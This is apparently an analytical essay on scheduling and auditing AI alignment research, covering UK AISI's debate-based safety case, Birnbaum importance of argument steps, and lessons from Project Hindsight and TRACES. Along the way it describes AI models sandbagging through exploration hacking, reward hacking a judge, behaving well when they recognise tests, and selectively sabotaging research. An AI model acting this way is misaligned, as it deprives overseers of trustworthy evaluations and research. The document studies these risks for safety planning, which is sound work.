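The safety work now takes half as long as before. It used to be exactly on time, and now it is six weeks late.

These numbers are invented, and with a different split the safety work could come out ahead. But Carlsmith gives a reason to worry that it won't, which is that capability research has more of the simple scores that make work easy to automate. He also gives a reason for hope. Companies have a strong incentive to stop models from cheating on their tasks or telling people what they want to hear, because these problems hinder capability research too. But he worries that the solutions might come too late in an intelligence explosion to leave enough time for alignment. He thinks it is extremely important for developers to be able to slow down, even if they succeed in automating alignment research.

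### Which work to do early and which to leave

If AI systems may soon do some of the research much faster, it might be better to leave that part until later. The philosopher Toby Ord (2014), in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*, looked at the general question of when such work is worth most. (An existential risk is a threat to humanity's survival or its long-term future.) He considered five effects, which apply to alignment research roughly as follows:

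- Nearsightedness: it is hard to see far ahead, so early work may turn out to be about the wrong problem. This favours waiting.
- Course setting: changing direction is easier before people have built careers and institutions around a plan.
- Self-improvement: somebody who learns a skill early can use it for longer.
- Growth: people who join a field early can recruit and train others.
- Serial depth: some work consists of many steps that people can only do one after another, so adding more people later doesn't make up for a late start.

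Ord concluded that people should do more work on course setting, self-improvement and growth "over the next decade". That decade ended in 2024. His reasons still hold for gates that are many years away, but they are much weaker for a gate in early 2027. For example, if a two-year programme for new alignment researchers starts in December 2026, nobody will finish it until December 2028.

Nobody knows which of these situations the field is in. In a later essay, *Broad Timelines*, Ord argues that there isn't enough evidence to pin down when AI will start to transform the world. He thinks this uncertainty matters for what each person should do, and even more for how people divide the work.

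For example, suppose there is a 20% chance that a gate comes in six months, a 30% chance that it comes in two years, and a 50% chance that it comes in five years. A four-month project will be on time in every case, an 18-month project has an 80% chance of being on time, and a four-year project has a 50% chance. Some researchers should start the four-year project now, even though the gate might be close. If the field waits 18 months to find out, the project will finish in month 66, too late even for the five-year gate. But not everyone should work on it, since there is a 50% chance that the gate comes first.

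The prospect of AI systems doing research strengthens the case for postponing work that they could later do quickly and that people could easily check. People would instead spend their time now on long sequences of steps that automation can't shorten much, and on the methods they need before they can trust any research done by AI.

The AI systems may be worse at the work than expected, or nobody might be able to tell whether their results are good. A plan that leaves work to them therefore needs a date for checking whether they can do it, early enough for people to take over the work. If the work is needed by month 30 and would take people 18 months, the company has to know by month 12 whether the AI systems can do it.

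## Which steps does a safety argument depend on most?

When a result is going to be late, the company has to decide whether to wait for it. The decision depends on how strong the safety argument would be without that result. Its absence might weaken the argument only slightly, or it could leave the company with no argument at all. A load-bearing step is a claim whose failure would defeat the argument or greatly weaken it.

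A safety case starts with a broad claim, for example that a system won't cause unacceptable harm in a certain setting. The developer splits this into narrower claims, and splits those again, until each is narrow enough to support with evidence such as a proof or a test result. As in the graph of a research plan, a claim may require all the claims below it to hold, or only one.

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) sets out UK AISI's example in a notation called "claims, arguments, evidence". Each claim comes with an argument for why the narrower claims or the evidence below it are enough to support it. The notation also has defeaters, which are possible facts that would undermine the evidence. Side-claims justify the way the developer has split a claim, such as the claim that a list of dangers is complete. The team left a box blank where it had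 no evidence.

The sketch is about an AI system that does AI research inside a company. One copy advises researchers but can't run code. Another works in an offline data centre for a fixed period, such as 12 hours, and sends back something like a research paper. Staff then reset the data centre. The company trains the system through debate and has to show that the system won't sabotage the research, for example by faking results. The argument needs all four of the claims listed near the start of this reference, but some have much stronger support than others.

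### Has the system learned to play well?

Smaller and smaller gains from further training are one sign that training has reached an equilibrium. A proof could also show that good play doesn't require an unrealistic amount of computing power. But a model may stop improving because it is exploration hacking.

Buhl and colleagues called it "mostly a hunch" that this is the main danger, and left the evidence box for that claim blank. They didn't know how to get robust evidence that a model isn't holding back, which they described as a major gap. One of their ideas was to freeze one debater and keep training the other to beat it. If the frozen debater's score barely drops, it probably wasn't ignoring much better strategies. This test would be weaker if both debaters were copies of the same model, because the one still in training might hold back too.

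*Exploration Hacking* (Jang, Falck and colleagues, 2026) has since made some progress by deliberately training models to resist RL and finding that simple forms of this behaviour are detectable.

Even debaters that try their best may not learn to play well. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) points out that most earlier theory assumed that the debaters already know how the judge decides. In the paper's model, the debaters have to learn this from the verdicts. The paper constructs cases where opposing debaters can't learn the right answers, although cooperating debaters could after a fixed number of mistakes. These cases are mathematical constructions, so they don't show that real debate training will fail.

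### Does the game reward correct answers?

To judge a question perfectly, people might have to consider every argument, counterargument, reply, and so on. Nobody can do this, so debaters follow a single path through the tree of arguments and a judge decides the last, simplest question. The developer has to show that this shortcut gives nearly the same answers as the full process, and that the full process would mostly give true answers.

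The shortcut fails if a dishonest debater can win with an obfuscated argument, one whose flaw is too hard to find. The sketch relied on a protocol that was unpublished at the time. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) later described it. One AI, the prover, splits its claim into subclaims, and another, the estimator, gives each subclaim a probability. The prover then has to pick a probability it thinks is wrong and say whether it is too high or too low. If even the prover can't find the flaw it has hidden, the estimator can give low probabilities to many subclaims, and the prover can't reliably point to a mistake.

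Some correct arguments also lose, because the protocol works only for stable arguments, where small changes in the probabilities of the subclaims don't change the conclusion much. Brown-Cohen and colleagues say this makes debate less useful but not less safe, since an honest estimator can still win on average against a dishonest prover.

An earlier preprint of this work had an error in its main theorem because of the way it defined stability, which three of the authors found and fixed. If a developer had relied on the earlier proof, their safety argument would have had a gap in an essential step, but an auditor counting debate papers would have got the same number before and after the fix.

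*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) improved the protocol further. Suppose one debater, Alice, claims that most papers in a field support some assumption, and lists two-thirds of them as supporting it. If she is lying about the majority, at least a sixth of all the papers must be wrongly listed, so her opponent, Bob, has at least a 1 in 4 chance of catching one by checking a paper from her list at random. But if Alice lists only 50 out of 99 papers, a single wrongly listed paper would overturn the majority, and Bob might have to check all 50 to find it. Under the new rules, Bob wins if he shows that Alice's argument is this fragile.

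Otherwise, they repeat the debate on the paper he picked, and continue until a person can judge what is left. With three levels and a 1 in 4 chance at each, one debate has a 1 in 64 chance of catching the lie. About 190 debates would give Bob a 95% chance of catching it at least once. If every claim had 99 subclaims, checking everything would take 99³ = 970,299 judgments.

The new guarantee holds for each individual question instead of on average, and honesty is a debater's best strategy whatever the opponent does. But the protocol covers the same class of problems as before. Li and colleagues also proved that no protocol that only asks humans for verdicts can do substantially better on these problems. The new work makes better use of the stability assumption, another of the boxes left blank in 2025, but doesn't show how often real research questions have stable arguments.

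### Are the judges good enough?

Both protocols also need accurate judges, and the sketch uses an AI model that imitates human judges. Buhl and colleagues expect random errors to average out during training, so they worry about systematic errors, such as a bias that a debater could exploit. They expect getting good human input to be one of the hardest parts of the safety case.

Encouragingly, lying may be harder than refuting a lie. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) found that models argued most persuasively for positions that matched their beliefs. But exposing a flaw helps only if the judge recognises it as a flaw, as *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) notes.

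In experiments with people, debate helps somewhat. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports five experiments with 507 judgments in total. Judges who weren't experts chose between two statements on subjects such as little-known technologies. Reading a debate raised their accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, but accuracy didn't improve when a single AI argued for one answer. Even after a debate, the judges were wrong 42.4% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, although the debates were short and about half of the judges started with a false belief about the subject.

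Among AI judges, GPT-5.2 improved from about 85% to 90% in one setting, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79%, though that drop could be due to chance. Developers therefore can't assume that an AI judge will benefit from debate as people do.

The best evidence from actual training comes from Google DeepMind. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model on maths problems with a weaker model as the judge. Without debate, the model soon learned to fool the judge, so its reward rose while its accuracy fell. When a critic argued against each solution, the judge stayed reliable much longer. The model's accuracy peaked at 74.7% with debate, compared with 72.6% without it and 77.3% for a model trained on the correct answers.

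However, debate worked only after the researchers limited the critic to 150 words. In early runs without a limit, the critic wrote longer and longer responses and won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured length. The researchers think that debaters will probably learn to exploit the judge unless something restrains them. They could fix this bias because they had noticed it, and they could measure the damage because maths problems have known answers, which questions in alignment research often lack.

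A few wrong verdicts from the judge may lead to many more mistakes by the learner. In some of the cases that Lechner and colleagues studied, the best learner makes d mistakes if the judge is always right, but at least in proportion to d × k mistakes if the judge is wrong k times. In ordinary online learning, by contrast, each extra error in the feedback eventually adds about one mistake. This is a worst-case result, so random errors might still average out, but a debater looking for a judge's weaknesses wouldn't produce random errors.

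### Will it stay honest, and is mostly honest enough?

A system that was honest in training might behave differently once it is deployed, so the sketch proposes continuing to train it during deployment. Every answer and action goes through a debate, and the developer regularly retrains the system on the results. The developer would need evidence that the retraining happens often enough and that the updates reach every copy of the model.

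This can't prevent the first few errors after a change in behaviour, so it works only where a few errors can't do serious harm. Otherwise, the developer would need other evidence that the model isn't just pretending to be aligned during training. UK AISI suggests averaging over many outputs so that no single response determines the outcome, but calls this a simple approach and says high-stakes uses need robust ones.

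The sketch therefore also has to show that rare errors are tolerable. Suppose the research system takes 1,000 actions per run, and one in 1,000 is bad on average. If sabotaging a paper takes at least five bad actions, and they happen independently, the chance of sabotage is about 0.4% per run.

UK AISI warns that an advanced model might choose where to make its errors. A model that behaves perfectly in four runs out of five and takes five bad actions in the other has the same error rate as one that takes a single bad action in every run, but it can sabotage 20% of the papers. Resetting the data centre stops the model from building on earlier runs, but may not stop the model from saving its errors for papers on a particular topic.

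As another safeguard, a version of the model checks each finished paper in several debates, and the company uses the paper only if it passes all of them. If each debate independently had a 50% chance of catching a false paper, the paper would pass ten debates about once in 1,000 times. But if the paper exploits a weakness in the judge, it may pass all ten.

The same judge also provides the reward during the original training and deployment. In the diagram of the safety case, the judge's accuracy appears only once, as part of the claim that the game rewards correct answers. Yet a systematic error in the judge's decisions would also undermine the retraining and the final check.

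### Measuring how much depends on a step

Engineers have a simple measure for this, called Birnbaum importance. *Operation comfort vs. the importance of system components* (2021) traces it to a 1969 work by Birnbaum. For a safety case, it is:

importance of a step = chance of success if the step holds − chance of success if it fails

*BDDs Strike Back* (2022) uses the same measure for fault trees, which are diagrams of how failures of parts can cause a whole system to fail. For fault trees, the measure is the difference in the chance of failure, which gives the same number.

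In an invented example, a developer's argument needs a training protocol to work and at least one of two checks to work. The protocol works with probability 0.7. Check 1, a set of behavioural tests, works with probability 0.5. Check 2, an inspection of the model's internals during similar tests, works with probability 0.6. If all three are independent, the chance that at least one check works is 1 − 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.8, and the argument succeeds with probability 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56.

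| Step | Probability | Success if it holds | Success if it fails | Importance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protocol | 0.7 | 0.80 | 0 | 0.80 |
| Check 1 | 0.5 | 0.70 | 0.42 | 0.28 |
| Check 2 | 0.6 | 0.70 | 0.35 | 0.35 |

The safety argument depends most on the protocol because nothing can replace it. The two checks back each other up, so losing one does less harm. But the argument would fail if both were lost, so a company shouldn't drop both just because each has a low score.

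### An assumption that both checks share

Now suppose that both checks work only if the model doesn't recognise that it is being tested. If it does recognise the test, it could behave well and keep any dangerous reasoning out of its internals until the test is over. Say the probability that it doesn't recognise the test is 0.8, and that the checks then work with probabilities of 0.5 and 0.6. The chance of success falls to 0.8 × 0.56 = 0.448.

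The next table adds the category that each step would have in an audit, with invented numbers of papers:

| Step | Category | Papers | Importance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protocol | Oversight | 6 | 0.64 |
| The model doesn't recognise tests | None | 0 | 0.56 |
| Check 2 | Interpretability | 30 | 0.28 |
| Check 1 | Evaluation | 40 | 0.224 |

The shared assumption is the second most important step, even though it has no category of its own. Seventy papers on the two checks could all depend on it, so a funder who saw them might overestimate how much backup the developer had.

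Real models sometimes suspect that they are being tested. *SayDo* (2026), a benchmark of hazardous tasks in both chat and robot control, didn't find that this suspicion had a systematic effect on outcomes. One model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, acted unsafely in 24% of the episodes where its reasoning showed suspicion and in 39% of the others, which fits the worry that tests make models look safer than they are. But in one episode, the model suspected a test, decided that the testers probably wanted it to follow an instruction to pour something, and poured it.

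A safety argument may also need more than one assumption about test awareness. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) compared six ways of studying whether open models can detect tests and found that the results were barely correlated, so a model might do badly on one measure and well on another. A developer would therefore have to say which kind of awareness could defeat each check.

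### Why the number of papers says little

A paper count is at best a rough and doubtful guide to how likely a step is to hold, since a problem can attract papers because nobody can solve it. But in this calculation, where the steps are independent, a step's importance doesn't depend on its own probability. The protocol's importance is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, from the assumption and the two checks. It would still be 0.64 if a hundred new papers raised the protocol's probability from 0.7 to 0.9.

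A step's importance depends on where it sits in the argument and how reliable the other steps are. *Operation comfort* gives the example of a system that works only if all three of its parts work, with reliabilities of 0.95, 0.99 and 0.96. The least reliable part is the most important, because the other two are more likely to be working when it fails. When either of two alternatives is enough, the more reliable one is more important, so check 2 is more important than check 1.

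A step with high importance isn't necessarily the best one to fund. *A measure of the importance of roads* (2021) gives Birnbaum importance as the rate at which the reliability of the whole system changes with that of one component. A project that raises the shared assumption from 0.8 to 0.9 therefore adds 0.1 × 0.56 = 0.056 to the chance of success. If the same money could raise check 1 from 0.5 to 0.9, it would add 0.4 × 0.224, or about 0.09, which is more. A funder needs to know both how important a step is and how much the money would improve it before the need-by date.

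### Guessed probabilities

Nobody can measure the chance that a debate protocol will work on a model that doesn't exist yet. The numbers in the example are guesses, and a calculation to three decimal places could make them look more precise than they are.

But some conclusions don't need exact numbers. In the example, as long as each check has at least an even chance of working when the model doesn't recognise tests, the protocol and the shared assumption both matter more than either check, whatever the other probabilities are. The order of those two is much less certain, because it depends on which is less likely to hold. If the protocol's probability were 0.85 instead of 0.7, the shared assumption would come first. An auditor can try a range of guesses for the probabilities and report only the rankings that stay the same.

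The ranking can also depend on the measure. Covariance importance reflects how closely a part's success varies with the whole system's success. According to *Component Importance Based on Dependence Measures* (2016), it tends to reverse Birnbaum's order in a system that needs two of its three parts. If the steps are independent, it equals Birnbaum importance times p(1 − p), where p is the probability that the step holds, so steps that are nearly certain to hold score low. In the invented example, both measures give the same top two steps and the same order for the checks.

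Buhl and colleagues used claims that are either true or false to keep their sketch readable, but they say a real safety case should preferably use probabilities. Several of the sketch's evidence boxes are still blank, so it is more useful for finding the steps the argument depends on most than for calculating a chance of success.

### Correlated steps

*A variance-based importance index for systems with dependent components* (2024) notes that Birnbaum's original measure for component lifetimes covered only systems with independent parts. Independence is a strong assumption in alignment, because the same team might develop several steps, or the same weakness in a model might defeat several of them.

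Positive correlation between steps strengthens a safety argument that needs every step to succeed, but weakens one that needs only one of them to. If an argument needs two steps that each have a probability of 0.7, it succeeds with a probability of 0.49 if they are independent, and 0.7 if they always succeed or fail together. If it needs only one of two checks to work, and their probabilities are 0.5 and 0.6, it succeeds with a probability of 0.8 if they are independent, but only 0.6 if the second check works whenever the first does.

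Adding a shared assumption is one way to put a correlation into the calculation. In the example, it also made each check less likely to work, because 0.5 and 0.6 became the chances given that the model doesn't recognise tests. If the original estimates had already allowed for test recognition, each check would have to be more reliable when the assumption holds, at 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 and 0.6/0.8 = 0.75. The argument would then succeed with a probability of about 0.51, which is still below 0.56 even though neither check has become less reliable on its own. The shared assumption would still rank second in importance, at 0.63 against the protocol's 0.73.

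The auditor has to notice a shared assumption before adding it. One way to find these assumptions is to ask, for each pair of alternatives, what single fact would make both fail.

### Claims that nobody wrote down

A developer who forgot the shared assumption would calculate 0.56 instead of 0.448. Better estimates for the protocol and the checks wouldn't reveal the mistake.

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) compares safety cases for frontier AI with those in industries such as nuclear power and aviation. It argues that a lot is missing from the AI work, which mostly assesses whether a finished model is safe to deploy and gives little attention to the decisions that made it safe or unsafe. An aircraft engine is safe because engineers reduced the risks throughout its design, and tests are only one part of the evidence. If a developer can show only that tests of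 the finished model found nothing wrong, most of that argument is missing.

UK AISI's debate sketch does better than this in one respect, because much of its argument is about how the company trains the system. But it starts with a pretrained model, so it doesn't cover choices about the pretraining data or about an architecture that makes the model's reasoning harder to read.

Feakins and colleagues also want a proper risk assessment before anyone writes the safety case. The developer would identify the hazards, estimate how likely and how severe the harm from each is, and try to remove or reduce them. Someone would then have to take responsibility for accepting the remaining risk. Without this work, a developer may build a careful argument about one danger and never consider another.

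A safety case can also present evidence without an argument. In one published template for a cyberattack safety case, Feakins and colleagues found a claim that the system posed no risk of a new kind of attack, with evidence directly below it and no explanation of why that evidence was sufficient. A reader couldn't tell which assumptions connected the test results to the claim, so an auditor couldn't assign those assumptions a probability.

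A safety case can become "paper safety", a bureaucratic exercise that confirms a decision somebody has already made. A full diagram can hide this just as a full category table can.

Methods from older industries won't solve all of this. Feakins and colleagues accept that many quantitative methods may struggle with systems as uncertain as frontier AI, and that nobody has settled which hazards developers should consider. Their example, on deceptive models and dangerous weapons capabilities, shows how to lay out such an argument, but they haven't tested whether this approach would catch more problems than the AI safety cases they criticise.

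A developer can at least include the chance of a missing claim in the calculation. If the list of claims in the example has a 0.9 chance of being complete, and a missing claim would defeat the argument, the overall chance of success falls from 0.448 to about 0.40. Completeness becomes the third most important step, ahead of both checks. Buhl and colleagues have a side-claim of this kind, that they have found all the important ways the full debate process could give false answers. They would support it with red-teaming to find any the team missed.

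## How well can dependencies between research results be known in advance?

Red-teaming may turn up a missing claim, but a more basic objection to dependency maps is that each arrow is a prediction about results nobody has yet. A category map describes existing work, so anyone can check it by reading the papers. If researchers make these predictions badly, an auditor who adds arrows to a category table is mixing guesses with facts, and a funder who follows the arrows might do worse than one who spreads money across all the categories.

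Category maps have practical advantages too. People who disagree about every plan can use the same map, and it has room for results whose use nobody has foreseen. It also helps specialists find their own part of the field. UK AISI, which drew up the debate safety case, used a category map when it wanted to recruit people. *Our priority research areas*, the list of questions for its alignment fund, sorts them by academic discipline and advises readers to go straight to their own subject. It warns readers not to treat the more detailed sections as more important, since much of the difference comes from what the institute's staff and collaborators have worked on so far.

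How much this weakens the case for dependency maps depends on how well people can predict what a future result will need. Two American studies from the 1960s offer some evidence, because their researchers traced finished technologies back to the work they depended on.

### Project Hindsight and TRACES

*Project HINDSIGHT* (1969), by the Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering, examined what the US Department of Defense had gained from its spending on research. Teams of scientists and engineers studied 20 weapons and other pieces of military equipment, including a howitzer, a navigation satellite and several nuclear missiles. The organisers wanted a balance of types and, where possible, equipment that had replaced something with a similar job. Each team looked for science and technology that the older version hadn't used. It traced each idea back to whoever had it first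 by asking the engineers where it had come from, then asking the people they named, and so on.

The teams recorded 710 "events", each a new idea and the work that first tested it. They classed 91% as technology and 9% as science. If the older equipment had used a cruder form of a technology, they traced the technology back only to when that equipment was new. Otherwise they generally stopped at about 1945, though they accepted some science from as early as 1935.

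In a 1967 summary in *Science*, Sherwin, who had overseen the project, and a colleague reported that a recognised defence need had motivated nearly 95% of the events. Only 0.3% came from undirected science, which is research done to understand something without a particular use in mind.

The US National Science Foundation, which funds a lot of undirected science, commissioned *Technology in Retrospect and Critical Events in Science (TRACES)* (1968). The study traced the histories of five innovations, going back as far as the 1850s: magnetic ferrites (used in early computer memory), the video tape recorder, the contraceptive pill, the electron microscope, and matrix isolation, a laboratory technique. Its history of ferrites starts with work on crystals in 1895 and ends with the first commercial use in computers in the early 1950s. TRACES found that undirected research, which it called "nonmission"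 research, had provided the origins of all five innovations.

| | Project Hindsight | TRACES |
|---|---|---|
| Sponsor | Department of Defense | National Science Foundation |
| Cases | 20 military systems, many with a predecessor | 5 mostly new civilian technologies |
| Earliest events | About 1945, or 1935 for science | 1850s |
| Latest events | During development of the system | When the innovation was first introduced |
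| Share from undirected research | 0.3% | About 70% |

### Why the two studies disagreed

The usual explanation is that Project Hindsight didn't look back far enough. In TRACES, about 70% of the undirected events happened more than 20 years before the innovation, so a study with a 20-year limit would have missed them.

This can't be the whole explanation, though. Of every 100 events in TRACES, about 70 were undirected, and about 21 of those happened in the last 20 years. Even if the other 30 events were all that recent, undirected research would still make up 21 of the 51 recent events, or 41%, which is far more than 0.3%.

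The choice of cases and the rules for counting probably explain much of the rest. Project Hindsight counted only what had changed since the previous version, so it left out anything that both versions relied on. The Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering acknowledged that if its teams had counted each use of Newton's laws, Maxwell's equations or Ohm's law, the total would have far exceeded the number of events they recorded. Most of the TRACES technologies were new, so there was less shared background to exclude. TRACES also stopped at the first introduction of each technology, which left out later engineering work, and each of its teams decided for itself what to class as undirected. Both sponsors got a result that suited the kind of research they funded.

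The two conclusions are closer than the percentages suggest. Project Hindsight found that science aimed at a known problem typically took nine years to reach a weapon, while some undirected science took 20 years or more. It described undirected research as "of immense value" over 50 years or longer. A study that covers about 20 years will miss most research that takes longer than that to become useful.

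Anyone who draws a dependency map of alignment research also has to decide how far back to trace the dependencies. A map that includes only what is new since the last model will leave out the methods that every model relies on. If the map goes back to the beginnings of learning theory, almost everything in the field will depend on undirected research, which won't help anyone decide what to fund this year.

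### Looking forwards instead of backwards

Both studies started with successes. Tracing a finished technology shows what its engineers used, but not whether they needed it. If any of three materials would have worked, the history records only the one they chose, which then looks like a strict requirement. Project Hindsight also had no control group and didn't study failures, which it described as extremely hard to define. Its 710 events don't show how many other ideas looked just as promising at the time and led nowhere.

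Working backwards seems fairly repeatable. Two teams traced the Mark 46 torpedo separately, and the team with the longer list found about 90% of the events on the other team's list. But both teams could examine a finished torpedo, whereas a planner has only a description of one.

The project produced some evidence about foresight. For at least three systems (the BULLPUP and LANCE missiles and the C-141 transport aircraft), the department reportedly started development only after being assured that the necessary science and technology already existed. According to the Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering, the dates of the events showed that these assurances were wrong. For LANCE, about 41% of the events came after development had started. The report's explanation is that designers judge a new system by extrapolating from their experience, and must extrapolate further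 when the system is more advanced.

The evidence is second-hand, because the project didn't investigate how the department managed these systems. The people who gave the assurances may also have been more confident in public than in private, since they presumably wanted the work to go ahead. The Minuteman II missile is harder to dismiss, because about 60% of its events came after development had started, even though it succeeded a very similar missile and its needs should have been easier to predict.

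Other findings are more encouraging for planners. Across all the systems, 67% of the events came before anyone designed the equipment. A planner who surveyed existing work could in principle have found those pieces, though the study doesn't show that anyone would have recognised them all as necessary. For the Mark 56 and 57 naval mines, engineers tried out uncertain technology in a separate phase before final development. The events for these mines were spread more evenly over time, rather than clustered around the start of development. Building an early version may therefore be one of the better ways to find out what the final version will need.

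Alignment researchers are probably in a worse position to predict dependencies than these engineers, who understood most of the physics and often had an older model to improve. But a safety case gives them some knowledge that a weapon designer lacked. Anyone who reads the safety argument for debate can see that it depends on an accurate judge, even if nobody knows how to get one. Researchers can be fairly sure about dependencies like this, much less sure how long the work will take, and least sure which requirements the plan has missed.

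### What if most questions are independent?

UK AISI describes most of its open questions as "parallelizable and modular", which suggests that alignment research has few dependencies. If so, the argument for category maps would be stronger, because an auditor wouldn't need arrows between the questions. A category table would hold almost everything that matters if it had three more columns: how long each answer will take, when it is needed for a gate, and whether it is essential to that gate.

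Extra money would also save time more directly. Suppose a safety case needs answers to 12 independent questions, and each takes one team a year. Three teams would finish in four years, six in two, and twelve in one. More than twelve teams would help only if they could split a question or try several approaches to it at once. A funder could worry mainly about getting enough teams started and much less about the order of the questions.

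All 12 answers would still share a deadline, however, and the developer might need every one of them. Project Hindsight gives an example from electronics. The transistor was one of the most important inventions of the period, but it would have done little to improve a missile's guidance computer if the capacitors and inductors had stayed large. Engineers could study a new type of capacitor without waiting for a better transistor, but a small computer needed both, along with compact power supplies and a light chassis. Someone reading a category table might have mistaken excellent progress on transistors for excellent progress on small computers.

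The example also shows that a dependency can become visible late. While circuits used bulky valves, engineers had less reason to worry about the size of a capacitor. Once they had transistors, the other components limited how small a circuit could be, and people who worked closely with the designers saw that those components had to shrink too.

UK AISI's list is less modular than the phrase suggests. The claim covers a majority of the questions, and the same agenda contains several that are linked in one way or another:

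- The team planned to publish a set of well-defined problems about prover-estimator debate, but only after the proof for the protocol was out.
- It wanted experiments on whether stability is a problem in practice, and also theorems for turning unstable arguments into stable ones. A mathematician can start on the theorems today, but they will be worth much less if the experiments show that instability is rare.
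- It acknowledged that many of the listed problems were "not concrete enough to work on yet". Somebody has to define such a problem before a dozen teams can work on it in parallel.

The list may also make problems in alignment research look more independent than they are, because the team was looking for well-defined problems that it could hand to specialists outside the field. Problems that can't be separated from the rest are poor candidates for that. Many of the dependencies would be in the commenter's "missing bucket" of problems that are too large to define first and solve afterwards.

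Working in parallel on an assumption can also create extra work later. Suppose oversight researchers assume, as UK AISI suggests, that another team will find the inputs that make a model behave badly. They prove that a protocol is safe if the search finds all of these inputs, but the other team delivers a method that finds 95% of them. Both teams have finished their tasks, but the proof doesn't apply to this method. Someone has to prove a version that tolerates missed inputs, or improve the search. Neither team scheduled this work, and it can't start until at least one of them knows what it can deliver. A plan with independent questions should therefore leave time at the end to combine the answers, and the teams should agree early on how good each answer has to be.

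### Logical order and research order

An arrow in a dependency map can represent either logical order or research order. In logical order, one claim depends on another. For example, a developer can't rely on a debate-trained system unless the debating game rewards correct answers. Research order is the order in which people can usefully study things, and it is often the reverse of logical order.

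The obfuscated arguments problem is an example of how work on what looks like a later step can reveal a flaw in an earlier one. In principle, researchers would first show that the game rewards honesty and then run experiments to see whether it works in practice. But UK AISI credits experiments with revealing the problem, which undermined the claim that honesty is the winning strategy. If researchers had waited for a complete theory before running experiments, they might have spent years on a proof for a game that didn't reward honesty.

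Project Hindsight found a similar pattern in science and engineering. Recent science suggested a fundamentally new way of doing something to the engineers in only two cases, the thermal battery and the transistor with other solid-state devices. More often, engineers were already using a process when scientists worked out why it behaved as it did, which helped the engineers improve it. People often built a device before anyone had found the explanation that logically comes first.

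Confusing the two orders can make a schedule wrong. Suppose a safety case needs a proof that takes 12 months and an experiment that takes three, and neither has to wait for the other. If the planner draws an arrow from the proof to the experiment because theory "comes first", the forward pass gives 15 months instead of the correct 12.

If one team has to do both, the order affects how soon it discovers a fatal problem. Say the proof has a 20% chance of failing, the experiment has an independent 40% chance, and either failure would end the project:

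- Proof first: 12 + 0.8 × 3 = 14.4 months of work on average
- Experiment first: 3 + 0.6 × 12 = 10.2 months of work on average

Starting with the experiment saves the team more than four months on average, although both orders take 15 months if nothing fails. In general, the team should start with the task that has the highest chance of failure per month of work. That chance is about 13% (40%/3) for the experiment and under 2% for the proof. The calculation assumes that a failure can't be repaired. In practice, the failure may point to a better method, as obfuscated arguments led to new versions of debate, so finding the failure early is even more valuable.

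Sometimes the order of research is mainly strategic. UK AISI starts with honesty partly because it is easier to define than other alignment goals, and partly because honest AI systems could help with the rest of the research without sabotaging it. Honesty doesn't logically have to come before, say, giving a model good values. An auditor who recorded this preference as a strict dependency would wrongly conclude that work on values had to wait.

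### How plan-based audits fail

An audit based on a plan relies on the plan's assumptions, which may be wrong even if the audit maps every dependency in the plan correctly. UK AISI focuses on honesty because many routes from misaligned AI to large-scale harm involve deception, but it claims only that honesty addresses "a reasonable portion" of the risks. An auditor who looked only for missing steps in the honesty argument could fill every gap and never examine the remaining risks. Project Hindsight's false assurances had a similar effect, because a schedule that assumes the technology already exists has no task for inventing it.

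A category map is less exposed to this problem because it doesn't depend on one theory of how alignment will succeed. But its choice of categories and list of threats also rest on assumptions, which are harder to dispute because nobody has written down what follows from them. With a written plan, critics can object to a particular step, and the people writing it may change their own minds. In a reply to the commenter who doubted debate, a member of the UK AISI team said that after working through the safety case, he saw exploration hacking as a larger part of the problem than before. He found this encouraging because exploration hacking might be tractable. Sorting papers into categories probably would not have produced that insight.

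A plan-anchored audit also misses work that would matter only if the plan failed. Suppose a plan has a 60% chance of working, and another approach has a 30% chance of working if the plan fails. Having both raises the chance of success to 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 72%. An auditor who looked only for steps in the first plan would give the second approach no credit for the added 12 percentage points.

A category map does better here, since the second approach usually has its own row. Project Hindsight's findings support keeping such rows. It examined several important scientific contributions that came from outside the recognised experts. Typically, the scientist and his peers knew about each other's work but disagreed about whether his approach had merit, and he had to move elsewhere and find new funding. At least four of the rejected ideas later became dominant technologies. Project Hindsight concluded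 that a strict test of cost-effectiveness would probably have stopped them, and recommended several sources of funding for every field.

However, the map may have no row for an approach that most experts have rejected and nobody will fund. Even when there is a row, the map doesn't show which part of the main plan the approach could replace.

A failed plan can still leave useful results. The US military spent years developing the NAVAHO missile, which never entered service. But when Project Hindsight's teams studied the origins of later missiles, aircraft and submarines, they repeatedly traced inertial navigation, on-board digital computers and liquid-fuelled rocket engines back to NAVAHO. The missile's demanding targets had given researchers definite goals, and other projects could use what they produced. Similarly, the commenter who didn't expect debate to work was glad that UK AISI's agenda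 still led to subproblems that would be broadly useful. Funding a plan that fails is therefore less of a loss if its subproblems also matter to other plans. An auditor can check this by asking which results would still be worth having if the main idea failed.

The last problem is false precision. If a planner enters "14 months" into a schedule, the software calculates a finish date to the day. Using ranges of durations helps with listed tasks but doesn't account for tasks nobody has thought of. Project Hindsight estimated that 20% to 30% of the needs for new technological knowledge emerged while a system was already in development, and up to 75% did for Minuteman II.

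These percentages give a sense of how much a plan might be missing, though they can't be applied directly to alignment. If a safety plan lists 20 necessary results and they make up 70% to 80% of what it will eventually need, another five to nine are missing. If they make up only 25%, another 60 are missing. A simulation that varied how long the 20 known results take, even over thousands of runs, would still leave out the missing ones.

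A category map avoids false dates by leaving dates out, but the uncertainty remains because a company still has to decide when to train or release its model. If the auditor doesn't write down an estimate, executives will use their own, and nobody will be able to check it. It is better for the auditor to give a rough range, say who supplied it, and leave a blank where nobody has a reasonable basis for a guess.

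### Which map to use when

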